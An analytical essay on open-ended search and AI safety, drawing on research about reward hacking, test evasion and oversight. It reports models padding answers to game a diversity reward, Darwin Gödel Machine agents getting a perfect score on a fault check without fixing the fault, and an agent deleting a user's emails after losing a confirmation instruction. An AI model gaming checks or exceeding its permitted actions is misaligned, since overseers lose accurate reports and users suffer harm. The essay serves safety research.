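Lehman and Stanley's hypothesis concerns ambitious goals, not modest ones like packing circles slightly better. It holds that ambitious objectives give almost no guidance toward the necessary stepping stones. In 2026, AI systems reached several goals that mathematicians had long considered very ambitious. One system disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists other results, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and solutions to many of Erdős's problems.

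The simplest interpretation is that pursuing an objective directly works. People stated these problems in advance, and the systems worked on them directly. Gangloff describes the unit distance result and similar contributions as pursuing a fixed objective within a mostly fixed set of concepts. If a goal counts as ambitious because decades of attempts have failed, then these results disprove the claim that ambitious goals cannot be reached by aiming at them.

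Another interpretation is that the models could succeed by pursuing an objective directly because people had already found the stepping stones. The models' training data contain centuries of definitions, lemmas and techniques, many of which mathematicians developed for other purposes. A problem a thousand steps away for someone starting from nothing might then be only a few steps away for a model. This would be consistent with Lehman and Stanley's argument, since they never denied that objectives work over short distances.

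Records of AI work on Erdős's problems give this interpretation some support. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a public register, with data up to June 2026, listed more cases of people and AI working together, and more AI searches of the literature, than cases of AI working alone. But the register only counts these activities and doesn't measure how much each contributed.

The two interpretations are compatible, since direct pursuit may have finished the work while undirected exploration supplied much of the material. But if defenders of the original hypothesis use the second interpretation to call every solved problem "close" after the fact, no evidence can count against the hypothesis. They would need a way to measure the distance to a solution before anyone finds it.

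A search can aim at a goal without scoring every step by its resemblance to that goal. In the maze, the program scored every robot by its distance from the goal and discarded those that took the necessary detour. A language model's final proof of a theorem has to meet a fixed standard, but along the way the model can try a lemma that looks nothing like the theorem, because it can reason about what the lemma would make possible. The new proofs are therefore strong evidence against a general ban on ambitious goals, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that scoring every step by its resemblance to the goal can mislead a search.

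They also do not show where the next problems and concepts will come from. Gangloff argues that mathematicians explore without a fixed objective when they choose questions and write new definitions, and that models do not yet do this. A system that developed a fruitful new field without being given its central questions would test this claim more directly than another solution to a famous problem.

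## Is a search without a fixed objective safer or riskier?

Much AI safety research concerns systems that raise their score in ways their designers did not want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. A search without a score might seem safer if the trouble comes from maximizing a flawed one, but people also use a score to predict roughly what a search will produce and to check the results.

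### Less pressure on a single score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes many searches that exploited a flawed score. When Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. GenProg, a program-repair system, was given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. Its version always returned an empty list, which passed. In a geophysics project, a search for underground rock layouts that would explain recorded echoes found some that scored very high, but an expert dismissed them as absurd.

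These cases are good evidence that searches exploit flawed scores, but they don't show how often, because the collection contains the most striking of 90 submissions. They also don't show that dropping the score would help, though there is an argument that it would. In a search for speed, a creature that gains speed by falling has many offspring, and some of them fall even faster. In novelty search, the next creature to fall the same way gets a low novelty score, so the trick is less likely to take over the population. MAP-Elites offers less protection because it still uses fitness within each cell. If the cells are divided by height, falling creatures could not displace short ones, but they could fill all the cells for tall ones.

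Another argument is that a varied collection leaves the final choice to people. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes this as useful for creative and design problems. One search for optical designs found one that doubled the performance of the best known solutions but included a lens more than 20 meters thick. Someone choosing from a collection could have skipped that design. But this works only for flaws people can see in collections small enough to inspect, and it doesn't prevent harm that candidates cause while the search is running.

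Ecoffet and colleagues add that perfect control over what agents want may not be desirable. Natural selection selects only for survival and reproduction, yet humans came to value justice and creativity for their own sake. But this is a single example, and it doesn't guarantee that artificial agents would come to value anything good for people.

### Why control is harder

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. For an image classifier, the first two are almost the same, because the experimenter both wants and rewards accuracy. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward only survival, on the guess that intelligence will eventually help agents survive. This experimenter influences the outcome only indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy.

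Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of evolution afterward. But cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem caused great ecological damage without solving it. The researchers acknowledge that they can offer few confident recommendations.

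Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against open-ended systems in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They conclude that people cannot reliably anticipate harmful results, because the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition means that later artifacts keep getting harder to predict. People can at least expect a system with a fixed reward to behave in ways that earn a high reward, but an open-ended system has no such target.

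They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

where h(A) is the harm it would do and Mₜ is the observer's knowledge after t artifacts. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if one artifact meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it. Suppose ε is 0.01. An inspector might approve a system because its tenth artifact has a risk of 0.002, although its fiftieth has a risk of 0.2.

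The formula describes this kind of failure but doesn't show how likely it is. Unpredictable results need not be dangerous, as Picbreeder's pictures show. The definition also requires that observers who keep watching get better at predicting, which is a reason to monitor a system continuously rather than inspect it once.

Some of the real cases in the paper are weak evidence about open-endedness. In one, an AI agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting a user's emails. This shows that a long-running agent can lose track of a constraint, but the agent was pursuing a given task, not searching for novelty. Sheth and colleagues also argue that a system cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once. They cite an agent platform whose library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The example fits the claim but doesn't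 prove the trade-off is unavoidable.

Open-ended search can also improve safety, for instance by generating varied attacks to test other systems. Sheth and colleagues accept this but argue that the same methods can still produce failures that are hard to foresee.

### When old test results mislead

An experiment supports the worry that tests go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that must check permissions before acting. A program can save effort by storing the result of a check and reusing it until a local record changes. Programs with this shortcut passed all the initial tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without changing the local record, and some programs began acting without permission.

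In 22 of 48 searches that used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an unsafe program stayed in first place under the old scores, although the archive also contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores and continued the search, all 48 ended with a program that was correct on the main tests, but separate tests still found three of these programs unsafe.

Safety also depended on which programs the researchers retested. In another experiment, with 72 searches, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the programs chosen to run left none, according to the main tests.

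These searches had a stated objective, to make the programs more efficient, so having one does not prevent this problem. The archive helped by preserving the correct programs, but it was also a risk because it kept the misleading scores.

### Which safeguards have researchers tried?

Sheth and colleagues propose four kinds of safeguard: oversight, constraints on exploration, alignment methods that adapt as the system changes, and continuous evaluation. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and hope that methods for exploring safely in reinforcement learning will carry over. Ecoffet and colleagues mostly propose experiments and benchmarks. Researchers have tried some of these ideas:

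| Safeguard | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Isolated computers, time limits and a record of every change | Used for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with no sign of malicious behavior |
| Testing again when conditions change | Effective in the permission experiments, apart from some failures on separate tests |
| A second AI agent that inspects candidates | Used in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* to bar suspected cheats from becoming parents |
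| Human choices during the search | Made a maze search more efficient, but that study did not test safety |
| Avoiding dangerous candidates without running them | Suggested as a benchmark by Ecoffet and colleagues |
| A limit on how much new artifacts may differ from earlier ones | Suggested by Sheth and colleagues |

The first result is reassuring about one small system, but it provides little evidence of how well isolation would hold against an agent that tried to escape. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can edit their own procedure for making modifications, so safeguards that depend on a fixed procedure may not work for them.

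The permission experiments also showed that detecting a failure isn't enough. If the current program and all the proposed replacements failed, one rule kept the current program running. Returning to an earlier program that passed the new tests, or pausing if none did, solved this problem.

Never running a dangerous candidate is harder than applying a minimal criterion, because a program normally has to run a candidate to find out whether it passes. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark in which novelty search must find as many behaviors as possible without testing a robot that crashes into a wall. They also suggest copying a search partway through and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar results, the search is more predictable than its critics fear.

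Sheth and colleagues also want overseers that evolve together with the system they watch. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a paper on a related idea, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, about agents and evaluators that evolve together.

### Can a search game a descriptor, a criterion or a judge?

A search can exploit anything that affects selection, including a measure of difference. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows exploited a gap in its foot-contact descriptor. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another case, in which researchers disabled a robot's gripper, expecting that the robot could then only push a box around. MAP-Elites, searching for ways to move the box to many different places, found movements that pressed the gripper against the box until the gripper opened and grasped it.

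The clearest evidence about learned measures comes from training language models. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answers that were both good and varied. They scored diversity with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings. For two answers with similarity s, the basic score is 1 − s², so identical answers score 0 and answers with a similarity of 0.6 score 0.64.

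On school mathematics problems, the quality reward depended only on the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look more varied. The researchers then counted diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question, but the model added superficially related text, such as a second word problem. The padding stopped when another model judged the quality of the whole response.

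Irrelevant text has the same effect here as the empty space outside the maze had on novelty search, because both offer endless differences that take no skill to produce. Novelty search may discourage repeating one trick, but it does not help much if there are unlimited slightly different tricks.

Evolution can also get around a pass-or-fail condition, such as a minimal criterion. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the normal environment, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance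 of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast whole lineages copied themselves in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to evade the test because they were competing to reproduce, so a minimal criterion may be safer in a search that rewards only novelty, but this case doesn't test that.

Zhang and colleagues used their Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a known fault in its agents. An automatic check scored how well each agent avoided the fault. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, and so ranked above an agent that had made real progress. Such cases were more common when the agents could see how the check worked.

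Model judges can also be wrong when nobody is trying to fool them. Co-Scientist is an AI system that proposes and reviews scientific hypotheses. In one test described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), its reviewer gave ideas an average novelty rating of 6.14, meaning very likely novel. With access to web search, it rated them 2.38, meaning trivial modifications of existing work. A search guided by the reviewer without web search would have rewarded ideas that were close to existing work. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports that pre-trained surrogate models were easier to exploit than feedback from a language model.

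### Should the search know what people like?

A judge that knows human taste creates another safety problem. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on advanced AI, argues for more work on systems that do not model human preferences or behavior, mainly because people need an independent way to check the results. Suppose a system designs a transit network that looks good to reviewers. Their approval is fairly good evidence that the network would work well if the system knows nothing about how people judge designs. It is weaker evidence if the system has a detailed model of human approval, because the design may convince reviewers without working well.

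Suppose that of 100 designs, 10 are good and look good, and another 10 look good but are bad. A design that looks good has a 50 percent chance of being good. If selecting for approval increases the number of bad designs that look good from 10 to 40, the chance falls to 20 percent.

The essay adds that a system with a good model of people is better able to manipulate them, and that bugs in such a system could have worse consequences. It supports these claims with arguments rather than experiments.

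The essay's concern applies to the choice of descriptor, although the essay isn't about open-ended search. Foot contact contains almost no information about human psychology, but it can only distinguish ways of using legs. A language model that judges interestingness, as in OMNI, can compare a far wider range of things because it has learned from human writing, but that training also gives it a model of people. Descriptors learned from sensor data fall in between, since they can cover more than a hand-made descriptor without learning human taste.

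A hand-made descriptor also doesn't exclude human psychology if another part of the system introduces it. OpenEvolve's grid may record only the length and diversity of programs, but the language model that writes those programs was trained on human text. Letting people select the parents, as on Picbreeder, has a similar problem because the search then favors whatever appeals to them, even if no part of the program models people.

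The essay acknowledges that avoiding human models is difficult. Without them, it is unclear how to tell a system what people want, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who made it. Human oversight can also teach a system about its overseers, so keeping all such information out might mean giving up oversight, which is an important safeguard.

A possible compromise is to let a language model guide the search, then check the results with a test that doesn't depend on human approval, such as a proof checker or a trial on a real robot. This could work for theorems and robot gaits, but not for pictures or stories, whose quality depends on what people think of them.
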